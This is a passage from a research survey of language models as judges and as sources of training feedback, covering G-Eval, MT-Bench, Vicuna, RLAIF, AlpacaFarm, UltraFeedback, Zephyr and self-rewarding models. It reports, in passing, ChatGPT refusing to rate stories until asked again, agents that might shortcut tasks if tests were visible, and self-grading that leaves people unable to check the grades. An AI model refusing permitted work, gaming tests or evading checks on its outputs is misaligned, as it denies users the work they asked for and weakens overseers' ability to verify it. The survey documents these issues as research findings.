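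Reinforcement learning with tests solves part of Self-Instruct's main problem, the poor quality of its answers, because nobody has to write example answers for the agent to imitate. The agent makes its own attempts, and those that pass the tests earn a reward. Developers instead need solvable tasks and tests that check the right thing.

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that makes training tasks by inserting bugs into working code and writing a description of each problem, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs by hand to train CriticGPT. The pipeline hides the test files that would reveal the bug, so the agent cannot take a shortcut. *Agent World Model* (2026) instead builds 1,000 artificial environments from scratch, covering areas such as shopping and travel, because environments made by people are hard to produce in large numbers.

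Developers also still use distillation. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) first trains agents on a stronger model's attempts at synthetic tasks, then uses reinforcement learning. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes using synthetic data in every phase of training a research agent, including an intermediate phase before post-training.

Much of this data still starts from something people made. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns existing documents into enough instructions for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It takes the answers almost word for word from the documents, which limits how much the model can make up. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tasks based on public code and on failures that DeepSeek's employees reported.

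Models now check tasks as well as write them, whereas Self-Instruct checked them with simple rules. DeepSeek trained its model to construct tasks and verify their quality. In *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a judge agent checks that each coding task runs, does not give away its solution, and has instructions that match its tests. It then repairs the defective tasks. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) uses a model to invent tasks and the tools for solving them, and derives the reward from rubrics.

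## Vicuna and MT-Bench: language models as judges of chatbots

Alpaca's developers had a model write their training data, but five of them compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher model's by hand. Later that month, another group of university researchers gave this job to GPT-4, using it as what is now called an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. The idea grew largely out of research on translation and summarization, where people had been trying to automate grading for about two decades.

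### Metrics that learned to grade

For most of that time, researchers graded a machine's text by counting the words it shared with a reference text written by a person. ROUGE-L, which Self-Instruct used to find near-duplicates, works this way, and so does BLEU, the usual measure for translation. Counting shared words penalizes good paraphrases. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the reference "people like foreign cars", for which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars".

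BERTScore compares meanings instead. It uses BERT, an earlier language model from Google, to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. Words with similar meanings get similar lists. The metric matches each word to the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) went further in *BLEURT* and trained BERT on human ratings to predict the rating a person would give. They did this because human ratings are expensive and too slow to collect every day while a system is in development. On one year's translations, BLEURT's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for BLEU (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship).

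BLEURT does almost the same job as the preference model in RLHF, but it came from a separate line of research. Translation researchers held a yearly competition to find the metric that best matched human ratings, and trained metrics were already doing well in it. These researchers also knew that metrics can go out of date. Sellam and colleagues warn that a metric trained on 2015 ratings may fail to distinguish between the best systems of 2019.

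A reference text is less useful for judging chatbots, whose answers can be good in many different ways. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) illustrates the problem with a question about how many albums a band would have if it had released two and then made two more. The correct answer, "4", scored zero on ROUGE, while the unfinished sentence "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced" scored 0.30. BERTScore and BLEURT also gave the unfinished sentence a higher score.

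In February 2023, Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, presented a metric that can work without a reference. It gives a language model a written instruction, such as to write a fluent summary of an article, and then calculates how likely the model would be to produce the text being graded:

score = log P(word 1) + log P(word 2) + … + log P(last word)

Each probability depends on the instruction, the article and the words so far. Anthropic had scored replies similarly in 2021. Fu and colleagues wanted to let users grade any quality they could describe, without collecting ratings first.

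The next step was to ask the model for a grade. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, published this method from Microsoft on March 29, 2023. It works as follows:

1. A prompt describes the task and one criterion, such as how coherent a summary is on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. The model writes its own list of steps for judging that criterion.
3. The model reads the article and the summary, follows the steps and gives a number.
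4. A program averages the possible numbers, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one.

GPT-4's output probabilities were not available, so the researchers asked it for a score 20 times and averaged the answers. If 12 of the answers are 3, six are 4 and two are 2, the final score is 3.2. Without averaging, many summaries would tie at 3.

Liu and colleagues compared the metrics on a set of news summaries that people had already rated:

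| Metric | How it grades a summary | Average correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | Shared words in the same order | 0.165 |
| BERTScore | Similar meanings | 0.225 |
| GPTScore | Probability of the text | 0.417 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | The model's rating | 0.401 |
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | The model's rating | 0.514 |

Asking a model for a rating worked no better than GPTScore until the model was GPT-4. With GPT-3.5, G-Eval also scored lower than UniEval, a smaller model trained for evaluation, which reached 0.474. The steps the model wrote for itself made little difference, since GPT-4 scored 0.500 without them. So most of the progress came from using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only that month.

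Liu and colleagues also found that GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries higher average scores than human-written ones, even when human judges preferred the human-written ones. They warned that a model trained on such scores might learn to raise its scores without writing better summaries.

### Replacing three English teachers

In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023), Chiang and Lee of National Taiwan University asked whether a model could substitute for human graders. They were less concerned with cost than with reliability, because human evaluation is hard to repeat and its quality varies a lot. In an earlier study, English teachers could tell stories by GPT-2, a weak 2019 model, from stories by people, but crowdworkers could not.

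Chiang and Lee hired three English teachers to rate 200 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and 200 stories by GPT-2, from 1 to 5, on grammar, coherence, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. The researchers gave four language models the same instructions and questions. The two weaker models showed no clear preference for the human stories, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT preferred them on every measure, as the teachers did. When asked to rate enjoyment, ChatGPT sometimes refused and answered that, as an AI, it could not experience any, so the researchers repeated the question until it gave a score.

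Text-davinci-003 agreed with the teachers only loosely. On enjoyment, the teachers rated the human stories 1.2 points higher on average, while text-davinci-003 rated them only 0.15 points higher. The correlation between the model's and the teachers' rankings of individual stories was about 0.4 for relevance but only 0.12 to 0.22 for the other qualities. The teachers hardly agreed with one another about enjoyment either, so there was little human consensus for the model to match. Ratings like these could show which of two writers was better over 200 stories, but they were a poor guide to the quality of any one story.

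The paper claims to be the first to propose language models as an alternative to human evaluation. It appeared in May 2023, after G-Eval and Vicuna, but describes ChatGPT's website as recently released, so the work is probably some months older. Anthropic had replaced human judges of harmlessness with a language model in December 2022, though for training rather than grading research systems.

### Vicuna and the 92% figure

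The method reached a wider public through Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot that LMSYS announced in a blog post on March 30, 2023. Students and faculty at Berkeley and several other universities built it for around $300 by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. They adapted Alpaca's training code but thought Alpaca's test questions had become too easy, because good chatbots could answer them so well that people struggled to see a difference.

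The team therefore had GPT-4 write harder questions, ten in each of eight categories, such as roleplay, coding and rough numerical estimates. Five chatbots answered all 80. GPT-4 then read Vicuna's answer next to a rival's and scored both out of 10. In the comparison with ChatGPT, Vicuna's scores added up to 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The team rounded this to "90%* ChatGPT Quality" in the post's title, with a note at the asterisk describing the evaluation as "fun and non-scientific".

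The note was fair, because Vicuna's total depended on its opponent. It got 638 points when compared with ChatGPT but 704 when compared with Alpaca, presumably for the same answers. The percentages also understated the gaps between models. LLaMA, which had no chat training, earned 74% of Vicuna's score, although GPT-4 preferred Vicuna on more than 90% of the questions. By that more direct measure, GPT-4 rated Vicuna as equal to or better than ChatGPT on 45% of the questions. LMSYS also noticed that GPT-4 was not very good at judging math and code.

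### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Ten weeks later, much of the same team tested the method properly in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper starts from a gap between standard test scores and what users like. On MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam, LLaMA-13B scored 47.0 and Vicuna-13B 52.1, but the difference was much more noticeable in conversation. When asked for three ways a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA repeated itself about the money supply, while Vicuna discussed interest rates, inflation and jobs.

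The researchers developed two ways to measure this. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions that they wrote by hand. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user puts the same question to two unnamed chatbots and votes for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

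An LLM judge can grade the answers in three formats:

- Pairwise comparison. The judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie.
- Single-answer grading. The judge gives one answer a score from 1 to 10.
- Reference-guided grading. The judge also sees a correct solution, which helps with math.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of chatbots grows, since 6 chatbots make 15 pairs and 20 make 190. Single-answer grading needs only one judgment per answer, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.

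When GPT-4 graded single answers on MT-Bench, LLaMA-13B scored 2.6 out of 10 and Vicuna-13B scored 6.4. But these scores partly measure style. When the researchers trained the smaller LLaMA-7B on only 3,000 good conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.7 to 6.0, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3.

### What could mislead the judges

Zheng and colleagues tested four possible weaknesses. To see whether the order of the answers matters, they had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude, Anthropic's model, in only 24%. When their verdicts changed, both usually favored whichever answer came first. The test was hard because the two answers were sometimes about equally good. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and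 the much weaker LLaMA-13B, it was consistent 99% of the time.

They also padded 23 answers by repeating a list in different words. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. A third test checked whether the models favored their own answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favor its own answers, and the data were too limited to show whether models favor themselves in general.

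The fourth weakness was math. In one question, a customer buys books that cost $280 in total, and two chatbots answer $115 and $295. GPT-4 judged $295 correct and wrote out a sum to support it, although it answered $280 when given only the question. In 20 trials with questions of this kind, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times. That fell to six when it solved the problem before judging, and to three when it solved the problem separately and then used its own solution as a reference.

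For the main study, the researchers had GPT-4 judge every pair of answers twice, swapping their order the second time. An answer won only if GPT-4 preferred it both times, and otherwise they recorded a tie.

### Why GPT-4 agreed with people 85% or 66% of the time

To find out whether GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones, the team collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people on answers by six chatbots. They call these people experts, and most were graduate students. These are the results for the first part of each question:

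| Who is compared | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 85% | 66% |
| Two people | 81% | 63% |
| A person and the human majority | 90% | 81% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 33% |

The often-repeated finding that GPT-4 agrees with people as much as people agree with each other comes from the first column. That column covers only cases where both sides picked a winner, which was 64% of the comparisons between GPT-4 and a person.

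Agreement drops when ties count, partly because a third possible verdict makes it harder to agree by luck. But counting ties also brings back the close cases, and GPT-4 and the human voters reached ties in different ways. The voters were told to use ties sparingly, so someone who saw little difference would often pick a winner anyway. GPT-4 was given a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict. The published percentages imply that when either side recorded a tie, the other did so only about a third of the time.

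GPT-4's slight lead over people also comes partly from how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs agrees, so human agreement is 33%. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, or 67%, even if its judgment is no better than theirs. Zheng and colleagues explain this in an appendix and suggest the human majority as a fairer standard, since no judge can agree with individual voters more often than the majority does. GPT-4 came close to that maximum without ties (85% out of a possible 90%) but fell further short with them (66% out of 81%).

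Agreement also depended on how evenly matched the chatbots were, rising from about 70% for close pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. The six chatbots ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. On 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with users 83% and 84% of the time, but these figures flatter them, because swapping the order of the answers changed their verdicts more often than GPT-4's, and those cases were not counted.

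### An evaluation problem with two links to alignment

By its stated aim, this was evaluation and data work, meant to make testing cheaper and faster. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly", and they use "alignment" to mean that a chatbot gives answers people prefer. They acknowledge gifts from a dozen or so organizations, including Google, Microsoft and Uber, but list no funder of AI safety research.

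The citations fit that reading. The reference list includes InstructGPT, Self-Instruct, Alpaca and Anthropic's April 2022 paper on training an assistant with RLHF, but not Constitutional AI, which had been public for six months, or OpenAI's critique paper. G-Eval's list includes InstructGPT and nothing from Anthropic. The Berkeley group may well have known about Constitutional AI, but its method doesn't depend on anything in that paper.

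One part of the study does resemble oversight research. When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed GPT-4's explanation and asked whether it was reasonable. Voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that such explanations could help people judge better, which was also the purpose of OpenAI's critique models. But they did not check whether the changed votes were more accurate, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong verdict would also change votes.

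Alignment researchers at Anthropic had already tested models as evaluators, most recently on the 438 comparisons in the Constitutional AI paper, so the university researchers were not the first to measure how well a language model can judge answers. But they published their prompts, questions and human votes, which let anyone with access to GPT-4 copy the method and check it against human judgments.

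The second link is RLHF. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models such as GPT-4 agree with people because they have often been trained on human preferences. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and the other evidence is mixed. In Chiang and Lee's study, the two models that sided with the teachers had both gone through RLHF, but one of them, text-davinci-003, was also about 26 times the size of one of the models that failed. In most of Fu and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-003 was a worse grader than text-davinci-001, which had not gone through reinforcement learning. But those tests graded a text by the probability the model assigned to it, and RLHF could distort those probabilities while making a model better at giving a verdict.

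An experiment in the MT-Bench paper suggests that a model can become a good judge without reinforcement learning. At first, Vicuna gave the same verdict no more than 16% of the time when the two answers were shown in the opposite order. After training on 20,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, it was consistent 65% of the time, like GPT-4, and agreed with users on 85.5% of cases without ties. The training used human comparisons directly, much as training a preference model does.

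Evaluation researchers would probably have started using LLM judges in 2023 even without Anthropic's work. They had wanted an automatic grader for years and had tried each new kind of language model as one. Several groups arrived at some version of the idea between February and June. It is harder to say how good their judges would have been without RLHF, since GPT-4 was trained with it.

### LLM judges in 2026

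GPT-4 cost money to use, and OpenAI could change it at any time, so researchers soon trained their own judges. In October 2023, Zhu and colleagues trained JudgeLM from Vicuna on GPT-4's verdicts on 100,000 questions. They report that JudgeLM agreed with GPT-4 more than 90% of the time, and compare this with the 82% agreement between people on MT-Bench. But agreement with GPT-4 doesn't show that JudgeLM predicts human preferences better than people do.

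Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) write in *JudgeArena* that LLM judging is now the dominant way to rank language models, and they credit MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena with making pairwise judging popular. Their software runs MT-Bench and three newer kinds of benchmark with any judge the user chooses. The judge they recommend, an open model with 31 billion parameters, matched the best closed model they tried. It costs about 25 cents per 1,000 judgments, while MT-Bench's human voters earned about a dollar for each two-part question.

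Agreement with people on single answers is much lower than in 2023. Lushtaku and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their best judges reached 0.17 on English conversations with 20 strong chatbots. A similar correction for chance would put GPT-4's results on MT-Bench at roughly 0.7 without ties and 0.5 with them. The judges have not necessarily become worse. Today's leading chatbots are much closer in quality than LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 were, and people disagree about them too. When the researchers themselves judged 200 conversations again, they reached a kappa of only 0.2. (They write that the LLM judges beat this figure, but none of those in their results does.)

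Averages over many conversations are more useful. The judge scores both answers from 0 to 10, and the software converts the gap into a probability with the same sigmoid formula that preference models use. Scores of 10 and 1 give the higher-scoring answer a 94% chance of winning, and scores of 10 and 9 give it 57%. These probabilities are soft labels, as in Constitutional AI, and they made the rankings more accurate here too. With 100 questions per chatbot, the estimated Elo ratings were off by 54 points on average, enough to make one of two equally good chatbots appear to win 58% of the time.

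Some of the problems from 2023 remain. Judges still tend to favor their own writing, and many benchmarks depend on closed models that their owners can alter or withdraw. OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which served as the judge for one of the multilingual benchmarks. Judges are also less reliable in some languages than in others. Lushtaku and colleagues could not rule out that the verdicts were no better than chance in three of the languages tested.

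## From judging chatbots to training them: Google's RLAIF study and the open models

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments to rank existing chatbots. Preference models also learn from judgments about which of two answers is better, so the same judge could help train new chatbots. Anthropic had used AI feedback this way to train for harmlessness in 2022. In 2023, researchers at Google, Meta and several universities extended the approach to general helpfulness, combining ideas from oversight research with work on benchmarks and synthetic data.

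### A direct test of AI labels against human ones

Anthropic had trained its constitutional assistant on a mixture of human and AI labels, so its results did not show how the two kinds of label compare under the same conditions. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) made that comparison at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which first appeared in September 2023. They credit Anthropic with exploring RLAIF first.

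The final version covers three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. The human comparisons came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had released after their own RLHF projects. Google's researchers had a language model, PaLM 2, label the same pairs of answers:

1. The prompt describes the task, sometimes with detailed criteria such as accuracy and coverage. It then gives the Reddit post and two summaries, numbered 1 and 2.
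2. The model explains which summary is better and why.
3. A program adds the explanation to the prompt, followed by "Preferred Summary=". The model's probabilities for "1" and "2" become a soft label, as in Constitutional AI.
4. The program repeats the process with the summaries in the opposite order and averages the two results.

Suppose the model gives summary A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The label for A is then the average, 0.75. A model that favored whichever summary came first might give A 0.9 and then 0.1, which average to 0.5 and show no preference. Small models often had this bias. The smallest version of PaLM 2 chose the same position in both orders for 56% of pairs, compared with 18% for the largest. Zheng and colleagues had already dealt with this problem by recording a tie. Lee and colleagues don't cite them, but do thank a colleague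 for pointing out the problem.

With its best prompt, the largest model agreed with the human choice on 78% of pairs of summaries. People agree with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs in this dataset, but the model's small lead probably means little because the researchers tested it only on pairs where the human labeler had been confident. Asking the model for an explanation before its choice usually raised agreement. Worked examples did not help with summaries, and putting eight of them in the prompt lowered agreement to 70%.

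The PaLM 2 labelers were instruction-tuned but not trained with reinforcement learning, which is further evidence that a useful judge does not need RLHF.

### Equal win rates, at a tenth of the cost

The researchers trained one preference model on the AI labels and another on the human labels, then used each to train a small version of PaLM 2 with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators compared the results with the starting model, which had learned from examples but not from comparisons:

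| What people compared | Summaries | Helpful conversation |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against the starting model | 71% preferred RLAIF | 63% preferred RLAIF |
| RLHF against the starting model | 73% preferred RLHF | 64% preferred RLHF |
| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% preferred RLAIF | 52% preferred RLAIF |

The differences between RLAIF and RLHF are not statistically significant. Both methods made summaries longer, and evaluators tend to like longer summaries. After a correction for length, the win rates on summaries fell to 59% for RLAIF and 61% for RLHF, so the two still did about equally well.

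On the harmless conversation task, evaluators rated 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model. This measure doesn't show whether the answers were useful, since a needless refusal counts as harmless.

Lee and colleagues estimate that a human label cost 67 cents and an AI label about 6 cents at GPT-4's prices at the time. They got no improvement from adding AI labels to human ones. Researchers are still working on combining the two, and the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a 2026 method that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones.

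The labeler was much larger than the model in training, so its labels may have passed on some of its greater ability. The researchers therefore repeated the summary experiment with a labeler the same size as that model. It agreed with people on only 63% of pairs, yet evaluators still preferred the resulting model's summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. A fairly inaccurate labeler can evidently provide a useful signal when its errors partly cancel out over many thousands of pairs.

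### Using the judge's score as the reward

A preference model learns from answers that the assistant wrote before reinforcement learning began. As training changes the assistant, its answers look less and less like those, and the preference model's scores become less reliable. Google's second method, direct RLAIF, avoids this by leaving out the preference model. A language model rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and a program turns the rating into a reward:

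score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

reward = 2 × (score − 1) / 9 − 1

P(7), for example, is the probability that the judge gives the answer a 7. The second line rescales the score from the range 1 to 10 to the range −1 to 1. If the judge is equally likely to give a 7 or an 8, the score is 7.5 and the reward is 2 × 6.5 / 9 − 1, or about 0.44. Because the score is an average, this reward falls between the 0.33 for an answer certain to get a 7 and the 0.56 for one certain to get an 8.

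Both parts of this method had been used before. Microsoft's G-Eval had averaged a judge's possible scores in the same way to evaluate summaries, and OpenAI had added a prompted model's verdicts directly to GPT-4's reward. Google combined the two to score overall quality and compared this method with ordinary RLAIF.

The judge has to evaluate every answer the assistant writes during training, which takes a lot of computation, so the researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 as the judge. People preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. They preferred direct RLAIF's summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF with a labeler of the same size 60% of the time, or 56% after the correction for length.

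For helpful conversation, the starting model was also the judge. It improved by training on its own ratings, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

### A cheap imitation of human labelers

Most university researchers could not experiment with RLHF, because each new method might need thousands of dollars' worth of human labels. Two months after releasing Alpaca, its Stanford developers published *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which used OpenAI's models to compare pairs of answers for $6 per 1,000 pairs, compared with $300 for crowdworkers. Researchers could test their methods on these labels and pay for human ones only at the end.

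The Stanford team wanted labels with the same faults as human ones. They used 13 combinations of models and prompts to imitate differences between people, and randomly reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate inconsistency. The resulting ranking of training methods and existing models nearly matched the ranking from human labels and human judges (a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match).

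The team also tested whether AI labels could replace human ones for good. They trained models on different labels, and crowdworkers compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003:

| Labels used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| The imitation of human labelers | 43% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did, a less favorable result than Google's. The experiments differed in many ways, but it probably matters that at Stanford the same pool of crowdworkers labeled the training data and judged the results, which gave the model trained on their labels an advantage. In Google's study, the human labels came from older datasets, and different people judged the results.

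Dubois and colleagues also found a danger in using one judge for both training and testing. When they used human labels for both, training the model toward higher scores eventually made its answers worse. When they used GPT-4 with a single prompt for both, the decline did not appear, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that more training was safe.

AlpacaFarm's stated aim was to make RLHF research cheaper, so it belongs with evaluation and data work. However, it has a financial link to AI safety because Open Philanthropy provided part of the funding.

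### Principles and ratings without reinforcement learning

Other groups used AI feedback to produce better examples for a model to imitate. Also in May 2023, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) described Dromedary, an assistant built from the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. People wrote fewer than 300 lines of text for it: 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples.

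LLaMA wrote more tasks with the Self-Instruct method. Before answering each one, it noted which principles applied. In one example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The assistant notes that the principles on helpfulness, candor and outdated knowledge apply, then answers that its knowledge ends in 2021. LLaMA was then trained on its own answers, with the principles and notes removed. On Vicuna's 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model, Dromedary, did better than Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but worse than Vicuna and ChatGPT.

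Sun and colleagues say that Constitutional AI was one inspiration for their principles. Their model considers the principles before it answers, while Anthropic's criticized a finished answer. In this respect their method is closer to OpenAI's deliberative alignment, published 19 months later, although OpenAI also trained its models on the reasoning.

Li, Yu and colleagues at Meta reversed the usual way of making synthetic data in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023). They took 502,000 human-written passages from the web and had a model write an instruction that each passage would answer. The model then rated each pair on a five-point scale, and a program kept the best 42,000 or so. After training on these and 3,200 human-written examples, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA beat text-davinci-003 in 84% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. The best competing model of that size trained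 without a stronger model's outputs won 72%.

Without the ratings, adding more of the generated data did not improve the model. Self-Instruct had filtered its tasks with simple rules, but Li and colleagues had the model select the best examples. The rest of their method comes from machine translation, where researchers had long created training data by translating texts in the target language back into the source language. Omer Levy and Timo Schick, two of Li's coauthors, had also worked on Unnatural Instructions.

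### A million judgments from GPT-4

Unlike these projects, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), from Tsinghua University and several partner institutions, gave other developers a large, general set of comparisons. The team collected 63,967 prompts and had each one answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 then read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a reason for each score. It also wrote a critique of every answer. In total, it produced more than a million pieces of feedback.

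The team trained a reward model on the data, then used it to improve a 13-billion-parameter chatbot through reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, the chatbot's average win rate on three sets of questions rose from 53% to 70%. On a sample that people also judged, GPT-4 gave the new chatbot a slightly higher win rate (67%) than people did (64%).

However, more than half of the roughly 750,000 comparisons used to train the reward model came from people, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic datasets. When trained only on GPT-4's labels, the model predicted human choices correctly 67% of the time, compared with 71% when trained on the full mixture.

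Researchers at the AI company Hugging Face did without human labels. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started with Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters:

1. The model learned to imitate about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5.
2. For each UltraFeedback prompt, a program took the answer with the highest average score as the winner and picked one of the other three at random as the loser.
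3. The model trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, or DPO.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues had published in May 2023, trains an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It puts the assistant's own probabilities into the sigmoid formula used for preference models:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × [ln(ratio for A) − ln(ratio for B)])

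The ratio for an answer is the probability that the assistant now gives it, divided by the probability that the starting model did. The number β controls how far the assistant may drift from the starting model, and Zephyr's developers set it at 0.1. Suppose training has made A ten times as likely as before and B half as likely. The logarithms of these ratios are 2.30 and −0.69, so the formula gives sigmoid(0.30), or about 57%. If A is the winning answer, training keeps raising this figure by making A more likely and B less likely.

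DPO took a few hours on 16 chips. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of the 6.86 scored by Llama2-Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta had trained on a large amount of human feedback. In one example the team chose, a user asks how many helicopters a person can eat in one sitting. The model's answer changed from a warning about the difficulty of digesting an "adult-sized helicopter" to "Zero" after DPO.

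In a shorter version of the training, learning from comparisons between answers with DPO raised the MT-Bench score from 6.64 to 7.00, while simply imitating the winning answers lowered it to 6.19. But GPT-4 provided the training scores and also graded MT-Bench, the same arrangement that hid a problem in AlpacaFarm. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favor models trained on its outputs. Zephyr was also much weaker than the leading closed models at math and coding, and its developers did not try to make it safe.

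### Models that grade themselves

UltraFeedback and Zephyr depended on GPT-4, a stronger model that belonged to another company. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, January 2024), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 instead wrote several answers to each prompt and scored them itself. A program turned the scores into preference pairs, and the model trained on them with DPO. The improved model then wrote and scored answers for the next round.

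The scoring prompt adds up points, to a maximum of five. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reproduces part of it. An answer gets one point for being relevant, another for addressing a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully.

After three rounds, the model had become a better judge and ranked above Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that developed out of AlpacaFarm's automatic test. The ranking probably overstates the model's ability, because the leaderboard uses an AI judge, and AlpacaFarm's developers had found that such judges prefer longer answers.

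Yuan and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, argue that AI agents with superhuman abilities will need superhuman feedback, which people cannot provide. This is close to the problem of scalable oversight. Their method, in which a model grades itself, addresses the shortage of good feedback but not the problem of supervision, because it gives people no way to check the grades. Two of the researchers, Xian Li and Jason Weston, had also worked on instruction backtranslation, where a model rated its own training data.

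Later researchers have studied where self-grading works. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier versions did poorly in mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps of its reasoning instead of whole answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation, but for a simplified version in which the reward is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. UltraFeedback also remains in use. In *Text2Grad* (2025), a model comments on answers to UltraFeedback questions and quotes the phrases that are good or bad, so that training can target them.

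### The training loop, the judge and the data

The citations show which earlier work the projects of 2023 acknowledged:

| Project | Constitutional AI | Self-Instruct | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's RLAIF study (Lee and colleagues) | Yes | No | No |
| AlpacaFarm (Dubois and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dromedary (Sun and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instruction backtranslation (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
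| UltraFeedback (Cui and colleagues) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zephyr (Tunstall and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |

AlpacaFarm and Dromedary came out shortly before the MT-Bench paper, so AlpacaFarm must have added its citation of that paper in a revision. Dromedary used the earlier Vicuna test from the group behind MT-Bench. Zephyr does cite Anthropic, but for its work on human feedback.

Five of the six projects cite Constitutional AI, which the evaluation researchers cited much less often. This makes sense because the projects were about training, and Anthropic had published the best-known example of training on a model's judgments. The projects took quite different things from it.

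The training loop came from alignment research. Google's study, AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback all used the RLHF sequence of comparisons, reward model and reinforcement learning, with AI labels at the same step as Anthropic had used them. DPO shortened the sequence but kept the comparisons and the formula.

These projects drew their methods of AI judging from both alignment research and chatbot evaluation. Google's prompt is close to Anthropic's. Both companies had a model choose between two marked answers and used its probabilities as soft labels. The open projects more often asked for a score on a fixed scale, as G-Eval and Vicuna's developers had done. Cui and colleagues cite AlpacaFarm and MT-Bench as evidence that AI can evaluate chatbots. Lambert, who also worked on Zephyr, writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the same judging setup that made preference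 data cheaper also made large-scale evaluation possible. For the open models, evaluation mostly came first. GPT-4 was already grading Vicuna in March 2023, before any of these groups had published a model trained on GPT-4's preferences.

Most of the tasks came from synthetic data research and chatbot users. AlpacaFarm reused Alpaca's tasks, Dromedary started from Self-Instruct's 175 seeds, and Zephyr's first stage used conversations generated in a similar way. UltraFeedback combined machine-written prompts with ones that ChatGPT users had shared online. The alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic supplied large public sets of human comparisons, which were hard to replace. Google used these as its baseline, and Cui and colleagues mixed them into their reward model's training data.

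By the end of 2023, a developer could follow Zephyr's recipe without using any of Anthropic's prompts or principles. Anthropic still influenced the recipe indirectly, because the recipe relied on UltraFeedback, a dataset meant to extend Anthropic's and Google's work on AI feedback to a wider range of subjects.

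## What the makers of current models say they use

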